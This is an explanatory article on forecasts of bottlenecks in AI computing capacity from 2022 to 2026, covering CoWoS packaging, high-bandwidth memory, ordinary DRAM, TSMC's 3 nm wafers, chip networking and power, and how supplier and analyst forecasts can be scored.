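# Forecasts of the bottlenecks in AI scaling, and how they turned out

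## How AI computing capacity is made, and what it means for an input to bind

AI scaling is the practice of making AI systems more capable by training and running them with more computing power, usually on more data. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. They often count hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. AI computing capacity has grown very fast since then, but shortages of chip packaging, memory, electric power and advanced wafers have each held it back for a time. A bottleneck forecast is a prediction of which input will run short, when, and by how much. Such forecasts guide decisions about new factories and power stations, and many predictions of how capable AI will be in a given year depend on them.

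### From money to a working cluster

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Their capital expenditure (capex) pays for chips, buildings and equipment. *Methodology*, which documents the research group Epoch AI's estimates of chip components, cites Amazon's guidance of $200 billion in capex for 2026. Some of the money goes to chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, and some to chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. All four of these designers rely on other companies for the main parts.

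AI processors are cut from leading-edge wafers, which are 12-inch silicon discs made on an advanced manufacturing process (5 nm or 3 nm for the main AI chips of 2025, though 2 nm is newer). Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that each costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it, and Epoch AI puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory stacks on one silicon base. TSMC does most of this too, using a process called CoWoS. These steps happen two to four months before the designer sells the chip, so problems at a factory affect data centres about a quarter later.

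Large models are trained on many chips at once. Chip networking, the links, switches and optical parts that let thousands of chips work together, comes from firms including Nvidia and Broadcom. Broadcom's management expected networking to reach about 40% of its AI revenue in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscalers house the chips in data centres that they build or lease from developers. The industry calls a building that is ready for servers a shell, which is an empty hall that already has power and water, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Utilities supply the electricity through a grid connection, or the owner builds on-site power, often gas turbines, to avoid waiting for one. TechSpot reports that single campuses may need up to 2 gigawatts.

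Training data comes from the public web, publishers who license their archives, paid writers and specialists and, increasingly, AI models. Unlike the other inputs, it does not add H100-equivalents. A shortage of data would instead limit how much a developer could gain from a larger training run.

### The scarcest input sets the total

To compare wafers with gigabytes and gigawatts, an analyst has to put them in the same unit. Epoch AI converts chips into the parts they use, and the same formulas run backwards give the number of chips that a year's supply of each part could support:

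- Wafers: chips = wafers × chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging
- Packaging: chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share that survive packaging
- Memory: chips = gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip × share that survive packaging

For power, the analyst divides the new supply by the power one chip uses, including its cooling and networking. The smallest result across all the inputs is the maximum number of chips that can be built and switched on that year. The input that gives this result is the binding constraint. Its shortage limits total output, so more of any other input would not increase it.

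Take an invented industry, with each input's yearly capacity in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Input | At the start | Packaging doubles | Memory then grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| HBM | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Chip networking | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Buildings with power | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Working capacity added | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

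At the start, packaging binds. Doubling it raises output by only a third, to 4.0 million chips, because memory then runs out. If memory makers expand by half, the factories could make 6 million chips, but there is only enough power for 5 million, so the other million would sit in a warehouse. A forecaster who watched only the packaging lines would have predicted output correctly at the start, but would have been 50% too high after packaging doubled.

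The binding input can also change while supply stays the same, so a forecast of supply alone would miss the shift. If a new chip design needs 50% more memory for the same computing capacity, the HBM in the first column supports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.0 million, and memory binds before packaging does. Chip designs have moved in this direction. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, up from 80 GB on the H100, though memory per unit of computing capacity rose by less because a B300 also has more computing capacity than an H100.

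An input's shadow price is what one more unit of it would be worth to the buyer. Suppose a working H100-equivalent is worth $30,000 to a hyperscaler and everything it needs apart from packaging costs $20,000. While packaging binds, the hyperscaler would pay up to $10,000 to have one more chip packaged, even if the work costs TSMC $500. Another memory stack would be worth nothing, since there is no chip to put it in. Once packaging capacity doubles, memory binds instead, and extra packaging is worth nothing. A part's cost is therefore a poor guide to how much a shortage of it can limit production. Every AI chip needs packaging, yet packaging was less than a fifth of the chips' component cost in 2024 and 2025.

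How long a shortage lasts depends on lead time, the time from deciding to expand an input to having the extra supply. In October 2026, for example, TSMC announced another 3 nm factory, which it plans to have in volume production in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张 [Zhang], 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call.

### Hard and soft constraints

Some shortages end sooner because buyers can outbid other customers for existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones, PCs and other products took most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore treats wafers as the softer constraint in that period, since AI chip designers could get more by outbidding other customers, whereas a hard constraint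 eases only when new capacity is built.

A buyer with 10% of an input can double its supply by taking another 10% from the other users, who lose a ninth of theirs. But a buyer with 90% can increase its supply by at most 11%, even if it takes all the remaining supply. A soft constraint therefore hardens as AI's share grows. AI chips took about a tenth of wafers in 2025, but forecasters could not assume from this that wafers would stay easy to get.

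For HBM, the answer also depends on the stage of the supply chain. Almost all HBM goes to AI, so AI buyers have hardly anyone to outbid for it. But the same three companies make ordinary DRAM, and they have moved capacity from it to HBM (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). AI buyers could therefore, with some delay, take factory space that had been used to make memory for phones.

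### How to tell that an input binds

Companies do not publish their shadow prices, so outsiders have to infer which input binds from other signs. The sign closest to the definition is an idle stock of the other inputs. If chips are waiting for power, then power binds, at least for their owner. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called power a bigger problem than the supply of chips. TechRadar reported this as Microsoft having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". The longer quotation in Techzine is conditional, saying that "you may actually have" such chips if you can't build fast enough near power, though Nadella also called the lack of ready shells "my problem today". Neither article gives a number of chips, and one company's problem does not show that power limited the industry's total capacity. Stocks can also build up for reasons other than a shortage of another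 input. Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses, and probably meant to sell them in China once it had export approval.

Prices are easier to observe. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, and the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory maker, put spot prices 30% to 50% above contract prices. This is strong evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that the shortage limits AI. Herbst reports that AI buyers were outbidding makers of phones and PCs, which had to raise prices, accept thinner margins or make fewer units. An input can also limit AI without a sharp price rise, because a supplier with long contracts may hold its prices down and ration its customers instead.

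Suppliers rationed their products, or put them on allocation, at several points in the supply chain in 2026. TSMC was dividing scarce 3 nm, 2 nm and packaging capacity among its customers, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Further down the chain, Wang (2026), in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*, reported on an electronics distributor that could not fully supply its existing customers. Rationing changes what people order. If a supplier can fill half of all orders and gives everyone half of what they ask for, each customer has a reason to ask for double. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, describe how DRAM buyers in the 1980s placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the others. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III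 printer, its managers could not separate real orders from phantom ones. Resellers cancelled orders when the rationing ended, and the excess stock and unneeded capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

For two decades, the evidence for this theory was mostly anecdotal. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, then found evidence in the records of 73 Chinese supermarkets that drew on one warehouse. The chance that a store would order a product on a given day was 12.8% when the warehouse's stock was in its lowest tenth and 9.6% otherwise. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, so stores gained nothing by exaggerating. The managers wanted the goods and were hoarding them. Orders can therefore overstate consumption even when buyers want everything they order. The effect was modest, adding between 6% and 19% to the measured gap between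 swings in shipments and swings in sales. It may not carry over from detergent to AI chips, where orders are larger and buyers often pay up front.

Sold-out order books have the same weakness, and "sold out" is used loosely. In August 2026 Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, cited industry sources who said that manufacturers had finished "much of" their allocation talks for the next year. In October SK Hynix said that more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity was under long-term agreements. Both are signs of a tight market, but neither means that every unit has been sold. Orders are stronger evidence when the supplier checks them against what customers are able to use. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it weighs demand against its customers' finances, data-centre construction and power supply, and that it had sent a team to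 the United States to check. It still found demand above supply and expected 2027 to be tighter, according to 박 (Park, 2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report of the call. TSMC has an interest in reporting strong demand, and chip shares were falling that day, but this is still better evidence than orders alone.

Payments are harder to fake. Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia has committed billions of dollars to reserve capacity at six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical engines, for delivery from 2027 through 2028. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A prepayment shows which input the buyer fears will run short later. That input may not be the one that binds today, and the prepayment may itself prevent the shortage. A large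 buyer may also be paying partly to keep its place ahead of rivals.

Epoch AI's shares of supply are a further check, but they are better evidence of a shortage for packaging than for HBM. The packaging share is measured against estimated capacity, so a share near 100% means full production lines. For HBM, Epoch AI measures supply by the value of what memory makers sold. AI designers would take nearly all of that even in a glut, because hardly anyone else buys HBM, so the claim that it was short rests more on suppliers' sold-out order books than on the share. A low share doesn't necessarily mean slack either. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of HBM went to buyers Epoch AI doesn't track, but Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of American export controls.

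### Scoring a forecast of a shortage

A bottleneck forecast is useful to people who can still act on it, so we can judge one by five questions. Did the forecaster name the specific input that came to bind, not just "chips" or "the supply chain"? Did they give a date? Did they estimate the size of the shortfall, so that a reader could tell a 5% delay from a halving of output? Did they correctly predict the order in which inputs would bind? In the invented industry above, a buyer who pays for more memory while packaging still binds gets no extra output that year. Did the forecast appear at least one lead time before the shortage? If a factory takes two years to build, a warning six months ahead may help one buyer reserve supply, but it comes too late to add any.

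A false alarm, a forecast that an input would bind by a date when it did not, has to count against the forecaster. Suppose there are seven inputs and one binds in each of four years. Someone who warns about all seven every year never misses a shortage, but 24 of their 28 warnings are wrong. Someone who names one input a year and is right twice misses two shortages, but a buyer who follows the advice spends half the money on inputs that do bind, instead of a seventh. It is easy to slip into warning about everything. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, spoke of bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers all at once. That may well be a fair description of a strained industry, since suppliers plan around one another and several inputs can be close to their limits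 together. But it could hardly fail as a forecast, and it would not tell anyone what to build first.

A shortage forecast deserves more leniency if it looks wrong only because people acted on it. If Nvidia's prepayments prevent a shortage of optical engines in 2028, for example, whoever predicted that shortage in 2026 will look wrong. When suppliers expand beyond their existing plans after a warning, the forecast should be compared with the supply they had planned before the warning, because the forecast was about what would happen without the extra capacity.

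## What ran short in the chip supply chain, 2022 to 2026

The AI build-out began in late 2022, and by 2023 Nvidia could not make chips as fast as its customers ordered them. At least one input has been in short supply ever since. Packaging ran short first, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then wafers made on TSMC's 3 nm process. The memory shortage also spread to ordinary DRAM, where it hurt makers of phones and PCs more than AI companies. The order of the shortages is fairly clear through 2025, but sources disagree about 2026, when several inputs were short at once.

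| Input | Short since | When it probably set AI chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 2023 | 2023 to early 2025 |
| HBM | 2024 | Mid-2025 to early 2026, perhaps later |
| Ordinary DRAM | Late 2025 | Probably never |
| 3 nm wafers | Early 2026 | 2026, though some analysts name HBM |
| Chip networking | Tight in 2026 | No good evidence that it ever did |

### Packaging and the GPU shortage of 2023

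Buyers of Nvidia's H100 waited months for delivery in 2023. The most likely cause was a shortage of CoWoS packaging. I-Connect007, a trade publication carrying research by the analyst firm TrendForce, dates that shortage to 2023. The evidence for 2023 is thinner than for later years because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates begin in 2024, and its *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and memory as all tight since 2023 without ranking them. The main evidence for packaging is that TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and that AI chips used a small share of wafers.

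An AI chip needs thousands of short, closely packed wires to move data quickly between its processor and its memory. Conventional packaging cannot fit these wires, which CoWoS instead places on a silicon base called an interposer. TSMC makes the packages on 12-inch wafers, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month.

A wafer a month of packaging capacity yields fewer chips when the chips are larger. The H100's processor die covers about 814 square millimetres, and each HBM stack takes up 11 by 11 millimetres, so a die with six stacks needs at least 1,500 square millimetres of interposer. Nvidia's next main chip, the B200, has two dies of about that size and eight stacks, and needs about 2,600. A packaging wafer therefore holds roughly 40% fewer B200s than H100s, but it carries more total computing capacity because each B200 has more than twice the capacity of an H100. After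 the switch, a forecast based on the H100's figures per wafer would have overestimated the number of chips and underestimated their total computing capacity.

The B200 also needed a newer version of the process, CoWoS-L, which at first produced more faulty packages. These faults were expensive because a failed package usually means losing a good processor die and several memory stacks. Epoch AI reports that a design change fixed the problem by late 2024.

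### Who used the components in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's component data, published in May 2026, are the best public record of these two years. Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold each quarter, mostly from company revenue, and adds chips that were still in stock or that export controls had stranded. It then works out the parts in those chips and moves them back about 8 to 10 weeks, to when the factories would have used them. Finally, it divides the quantity of each part by an estimate of world supply. The wafer supply estimate comes from TSMC's revenue at each process and the price of a wafer; the packaging estimate comes from analysts' year-end capacity figures, with a straight line drawn between them; and the HBM estimate comes from suppliers' sales and market shares.

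On this measure, the four companies used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, 90% of HBM and 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. In 2024 they used about 66% of HBM and 7% of wafers. The Epoch AI figures quoted earlier, over 90% for packaging and HBM and about 12% for wafers, are higher because they compare the chips of 2025 with supply in an earlier window, and supply was growing fast. That window ran from September 2024 to August 2025 for wafers and from November 2024 to November 2025 for packaging and HBM. The announcement that launched the data gives a wafer share of about 11% in 2024 and 2025, which is higher than this measure's figure for either year. None of these differences affects the ranking.

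Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for $19 billion of the increase, going from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. Spending on packaging rose from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion, and spending on processor dies from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion.

Packaging seems to have stopped being the limit after the first quarter of 2025. The four companies used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. TechPowerUp also reported in October 2024 that customers wanted far more CoWoS than TSMC could supply, even with capacity doubling that year and the next.

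The date of the easing is less certain. If capacity grew steadily from 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, it was about 15% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first. That alone would cut use from 99% of supply to 86%, so nearly all of the measured easing comes from an assumption about when new lines opened. If TSMC opened most of them in the autumn, packaging stayed tight for longer. Epoch AI calls its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 fragile, because estimated use exceeds estimated supply in many of its simulations.

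TSMC also gave a gloomier account in October 2025, when its managers called capacity for AI "very tight" in both wafers and packaging, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Both accounts can be right because CoWoS comes in more than one type. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of the older type, CoWoS-S, built up in mid-2025 while the CoWoS-L that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need remained scarce. Other chip designers also used some of the 14% to 17% of capacity that the four companies did not. Packaging probably stopped limiting the industry as a whole around the middle of 2025, but it may have continued to limit Nvidia after that.

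Some of the scarce packaging capacity was wasted. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, leaving the company with 600,000 to 700,000 that it could not sell. Epoch AI's dates imply that these chips were packaged in the two quarters when capacity was tightest. Even a perfect forecast of packaging capacity would therefore have overestimated the number of useful chips produced.

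### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2026

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so every figure is an outside estimate. Epoch AI collected the estimates for 2023 to 2025 from analysts, and the growth rates use the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
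| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |

The 2026 figure is from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which reports estimates by institutional investors. Epoch AI uses a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000. The higher estimate is more likely to be right, because other sources support it. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026), written for the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000, and another TrendForce report gives 120,000 to 130,000. The lower range resembles older forecasts. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) forecast a capacity of 90,000 for the end of 2026, and in mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected 88,000.

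Capacity thus grew about ninefold in three years. This fits an undated TrendForce report that quotes a TSMC packaging executive as saying the company had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity each year for three years. Other packaging companies were due to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month beyond TSMC's own capacity. In June 2026, investors still put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of the year.

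### High-bandwidth memory from 2025

The memory market tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four companies' share of HBM was 64% to 68% in every quarter of 2024, about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Supply grew, with sales rising from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled, raising its share of the market from 46% to 69%.

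American export controls eased the HBM shortage for American companies for a few months. Chinese buyers had been stockpiling HBM, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024. They left the market when the controls took effect at the end of that month. New chips then used up the freed supply because they carried more memory, about twice as much on the B300 as on the H200 it replaced.

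The behaviour of buyers and sellers is better evidence of a shortage than the share. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make for the year. Nvidia told investors that it was ordering early to secure parts with long lead times. According to Epoch AI, customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

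Demand for HBM per chip kept growing in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that AMD's next chip would carry 50% more HBM than its predecessor and Nvidia's Rubin Ultra about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia also wanted the next generation of HBM, HBM4, to run at about 11 gigabits a second per pin, and memory makers struggled to reach that speed without discarding too many parts. Their factories' nominal output therefore overstated how much memory Nvidia could use.

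### How the shortage reached phones and PCs

HBM starts on the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM, but according to Chiam and colleagues, it takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, and HBM4 takes nearly four times as much.

HBM uses more wafer per gigabyte for two reasons. An HBM die has vertical connections running through it and a much wider interface to the processor, and both take up area that could have held memory. The dies are also stacked, and one bad layer can ruin the others. Suppose, for illustration, that an HBM die needs twice the area for the same amount of memory and that each layer has a 97% chance of being sound after stacking. A stack of eight then works 78% of the time and a stack of twelve 69% of the time, so the stack of twelve uses 2.9 times as much wafer for each gigabyte sold (2 ÷ 0.69). Taller stacks make the ratio worse because they fail more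 often, and Google's and Amazon's newer chips were both moving from eight layers to twelve.

When a memory maker switches wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM was a little under 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in gigabytes. Because each gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity, HBM would have used more than a fifth of all DRAM wafer capacity. Total capacity was still growing, but HBM took most of the growth.

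Besides HBM, demand for ordinary server memory contributed to the shortage. Each processor in Nvidia's new server racks came with 1,536 GB of ordinary memory, up from 512 GB, and cloud companies were replacing old servers at the same time. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026. In *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, Uko (2026) reported in June that an industry coalition had appealed to the American government over the shortage, which threatened to raise prices for cars, medical devices and telecoms equipment.

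High DRAM prices then made HBM harder to get. Memory makers had moved capacity to HBM because it earned more, but by early 2026 ordinary memory earned about as much or more, so AI companies had to offer higher prices to get more HBM. Weak phone sales could free only a little capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would release memory equal, in gigabytes, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would yield only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM, or roughly a quarter of the year's demand. The analysts' main forecast was a fall of only 10% to 15%.

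The table at the start still rates ordinary DRAM "probably never" because AI companies could outbid other buyers, and the shortage mostly reduced those buyers' output.

### 3 nm wafers in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. In 2026 that became much harder, because the main AI chips all moved to the same process within about a year. Nvidia went from TSMC's 5 nm family for its Blackwell chips to N3, TSMC's 3 nm family, for its Rubin chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's new line also use N3. Until then, TSMC had mostly used N3 to make chips for phones and PCs.

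Moving AI chips from 5 nm to 3 nm would have strained 3 nm supply even if chip output had not grown. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI chips took about 380,000 of the 3.8 million wafers made at 3 and 5 nm in 2025, or 10%. Only 1.4 million of those wafers were 3 nm. If every AI chip had been made at 3 nm that year, AI would have needed about 27% of the world's 3 nm supply. This estimate is a little high, because a 3 nm wafer holds more transistors. AI's 10% share of the two processes combined was therefore a poor guide to how much spare capacity it would have in 2026.

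AI chip output was also growing fast. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year, and modelled 86% for 2027. Their definition is wider than Epoch AI's because it also includes server processors and networking chips, so comparing their 60% with Epoch AI's 10% overstates the growth. The 2027 projection assumes that phone makers move to TSMC's 2 nm process or go without.

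According to the analysts, TSMC's output was limited by cleanroom space, the filtered factory floor needed before machines can be installed, and the company would not have enough of it for two years. To get more from its existing buildings, TSMC converted 5 nm machines to 3 nm, moved some production steps to other factories and ran its lines beyond their rated capacity. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. Shipments had averaged about 133,000 a month at the end of 2025, so output probably grew by a fifth or more in half a year, but demand still exceeded it.

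The memory shortage gave AI companies some relief in wafer supply, because expensive memory raises phone prices, people buy fewer phones, and phone makers then need fewer processors. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, provided Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging for them.

The price of 3 nm wafers was a poor measure of how scarce they were. DRAM prices rose more than fivefold, while TechNode reported a 15% rise in 3 nm prices for the second half of 2026. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, joked about envying a memory maker's 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 67.7%) but said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise. Instead of raising prices that much, TSMC decides how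 many wafers each customer gets. In September 2026 Amazon's chip unit received a larger 3 nm allocation, according to Chen, while Nvidia and Apple still had the most.

The shortage had not eased by the end of the year. 郑 (Zheng, 2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that, on TSMC's October earnings call, Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. 张 reported from the same call that TSMC had brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027, but that was still too late to add to supply in 2026.

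Wei's explanation had changed by December. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that Wei told a room of customers that month that there were no extra wafers and, partly joking, blamed the heads of the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, who were present. In July, TSMC's finance chief had said that the company saw no bottlenecks to its expansion, since it planned well ahead with its toolmakers. But it would make sense for tools to run short next, because TSMC needs machines to fill its cleanrooms once they are built, and every other chipmaker is expanding too.

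### Which shortage came first in 2026

Everyone agrees that 3 nm wafers, HBM and packaging were all short in 2026, but they disagree about which shortage limited total output. Chiam and colleagues thought it was wafers, and expected HBM to become the limit as soon as more wafers were available. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a consultancy's review of the first half of the year, identifies HBM as the main limit. Chuang (2026) took a similar view in July in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*.

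TechSoda's argument is more about certification than volume. Nvidia has to test and approve each supplier's HBM4 before using it, so a memory maker's spare capacity doesn't help until its HBM4 is approved. In June 2026 Nvidia approved all three suppliers, with SK Hynix expected to get 60% to 70% of the orders for Rubin. The argument explains well which memory maker wins orders, but it is weaker evidence that memory limited the number of AI chips, because approving more suppliers should raise the usable supply.

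Sources also disagree about packaging. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as limited but easing. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described a persistent shortage that had spread to packaging machines, substrates and materials. In July, Wei told investors that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". The TSMC packaging executive quoted by TrendForce was more optimistic, saying that the company was "very close" to meeting demand.

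Much of this disagreement probably arose because TSMC, according to Chiam and colleagues, sized its packaging lines to match the 3 nm wafers it expected to have. If the two run out at about the same point, a customer can accurately blame either, and a small delay in one determines which limits production in a given month. Customers had more alternatives for packaging than for 3 nm wafers, which had no comparable second source in this quantity. Nvidia sent some H200s to Amkor, an outside packaging company, and Google and Amazon were starting to use EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Wei welcomed that competition because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

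Wafers were therefore probably the main shortage in 2026, but the case for them is only slightly stronger than for the alternatives. No evidence has emerged of finished dies piling up for lack of memory, or of memory piling up for lack of dies, either of which would settle the question. A forecaster who named HBM for 2026 therefore deserves most of the credit given to one who named 3 nm wafers. A forecaster who expected ample packaging that year was wrong by any of these accounts.

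### Was chip networking ever the limit?

There is less public evidence about switches, cables and optical modules (the parts that turn electrical signals into light and back) than about chip components. Epoch AI's component data excludes networking, so it can't show whether networking parts ran short. SemiAnalysis, TrendForce and TSMC did not exclude networking, and they say AI chips were held back by packaging, memory and wafers and, further along, by data centres and power. None of them reports finished AI chips standing idle for lack of switches or optics.

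Sales also suggest that networking parts were not what customers could not get. Broadcom expected networking to make up 40% of its AI revenue in one quarter of 2026, up from about a third in the quarter before, although higher prices could explain part of the rise.

Networking parts showed signs of strain in 2026. The newest switch chips from Nvidia and Broadcom use N3, as do the signal processors inside the fastest optical modules, according to Chiam and colleagues, so they compete with AI chips for the same wafers. The wafer shortage could therefore have delayed switches in 2026, and more networking factories would not have fixed that. Nvidia's prepayments for optical engines suggest that it feared a shortage of them in 2027 or 2028. TSMC began making COUPE, its technology for building optical links into chip packages, only in July 2026, and Wei expected it to become important over the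 next few years. If optical parts do become the limit, it will more likely be when customers move to these new designs in large numbers, before TSMC and its partners have years of practice making them.

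## Forecasts by chip suppliers and market analysts

Chip suppliers and the analysts who follow them know more about the inputs to AI chips than any other forecasters. TSMC sees its customers' designs years before the chips go on sale, and analysts talk to TSMC's equipment suppliers. Since 2023, the best of these forecasters have usually identified which input would be the bottleneck, but most underestimated how much of it the industry would need. They predicted demand less accurately than supply because demand came from a few cloud companies that kept expanding their plans.

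### How suppliers and analysts make their forecasts

TSMC plans its capacity by adding up what customers expect to order and comparing the total with its own estimate of the whole market. By early 2026, customers were starting this planning with TSMC at least two to three years ahead, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company also questions its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies.

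TSMC's planners question the total of their customers' forecasts. On the company's July 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei said that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose three chip designers compete to supply 1 million chips, and each expects to win half of the business. Their forecasts are honest but add up to 1.5 million, so TSMC should plan for a third less. But a high total can also mean that the market has grown, and the order book looks the same in both cases. If TSMC always cut the total by a third, it would run short of capacity in a boom.

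Analysts cannot see the order book, so they question companies in the supply chain. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, by Creative Strategies, reports from such checks that TSMC repeatedly raised its planned CoWoS capacity and that Nvidia had secured most of the additions. *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a SemiAnalysis report covering 28 upstream suppliers, found that TSMC was placing rush orders for packaging equipment. Such orders are good evidence of capacity to come, because TSMC needs the equipment before it can package more chips.

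The most detailed forecasts come from factory-by-factory models. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes the one SemiAnalysis uses for memory. Its analysts estimate the output and expansion of each factory, compare the total with demand for each type of memory, and use the gap to forecast prices, revenue and margins. The supply estimates should be fairly reliable for as long as it takes to build a factory, since a factory that will open next year is already under construction, but the demand estimates can go wrong within months. To forecast supply further ahead, analysts have to guess at decisions suppliers haven't made yet.

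Many analysts' forecasts also depend heavily on what the supplier has announced. Before TSMC's July 2026 results, analysts' average forecast for its capex that year was $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). This was close to the midpoint of TSMC's own guidance of $52 billion to $56 billion. After TSMC raised its budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, Morningstar raised its forecasts of the company's capex for 2026 to 2030 by 22% on average. An average of many such forecasts probably adds little to what TSMC has already published.

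### The packaging forecasts of 2023

In the summer of 2023, buyers already knew that CoWoS capacity was short, and forecasters were estimating how fast TSMC would expand it. TechPowerUp (2023) reported TrendForce's projection that capacity would reach 12,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023) cited reports that TSMC planned to reach 11,000 by then and 14,500 to 16,600 a year later.

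A forecast from that August was much less accurate. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a review of old forecasts for the research firm Creative Strategies, describes it without naming the forecaster. The forecaster expected the whole industry to have 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and saw little chance that packaging would be a serious bottleneck after 2024.

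| Forecast made | For | Wafers a month | Later estimate for TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (TrendForce) | End of 2023 | 12,000 | 13,000–16,000 |
| July 2023 (3D InCites) | End of 2024 | 14,500–16,600 | 35,000–40,000 |
| August 2023 (Bajarin) | Second half of 2024 | 20,000–25,000 | 35,000–40,000 at year end |
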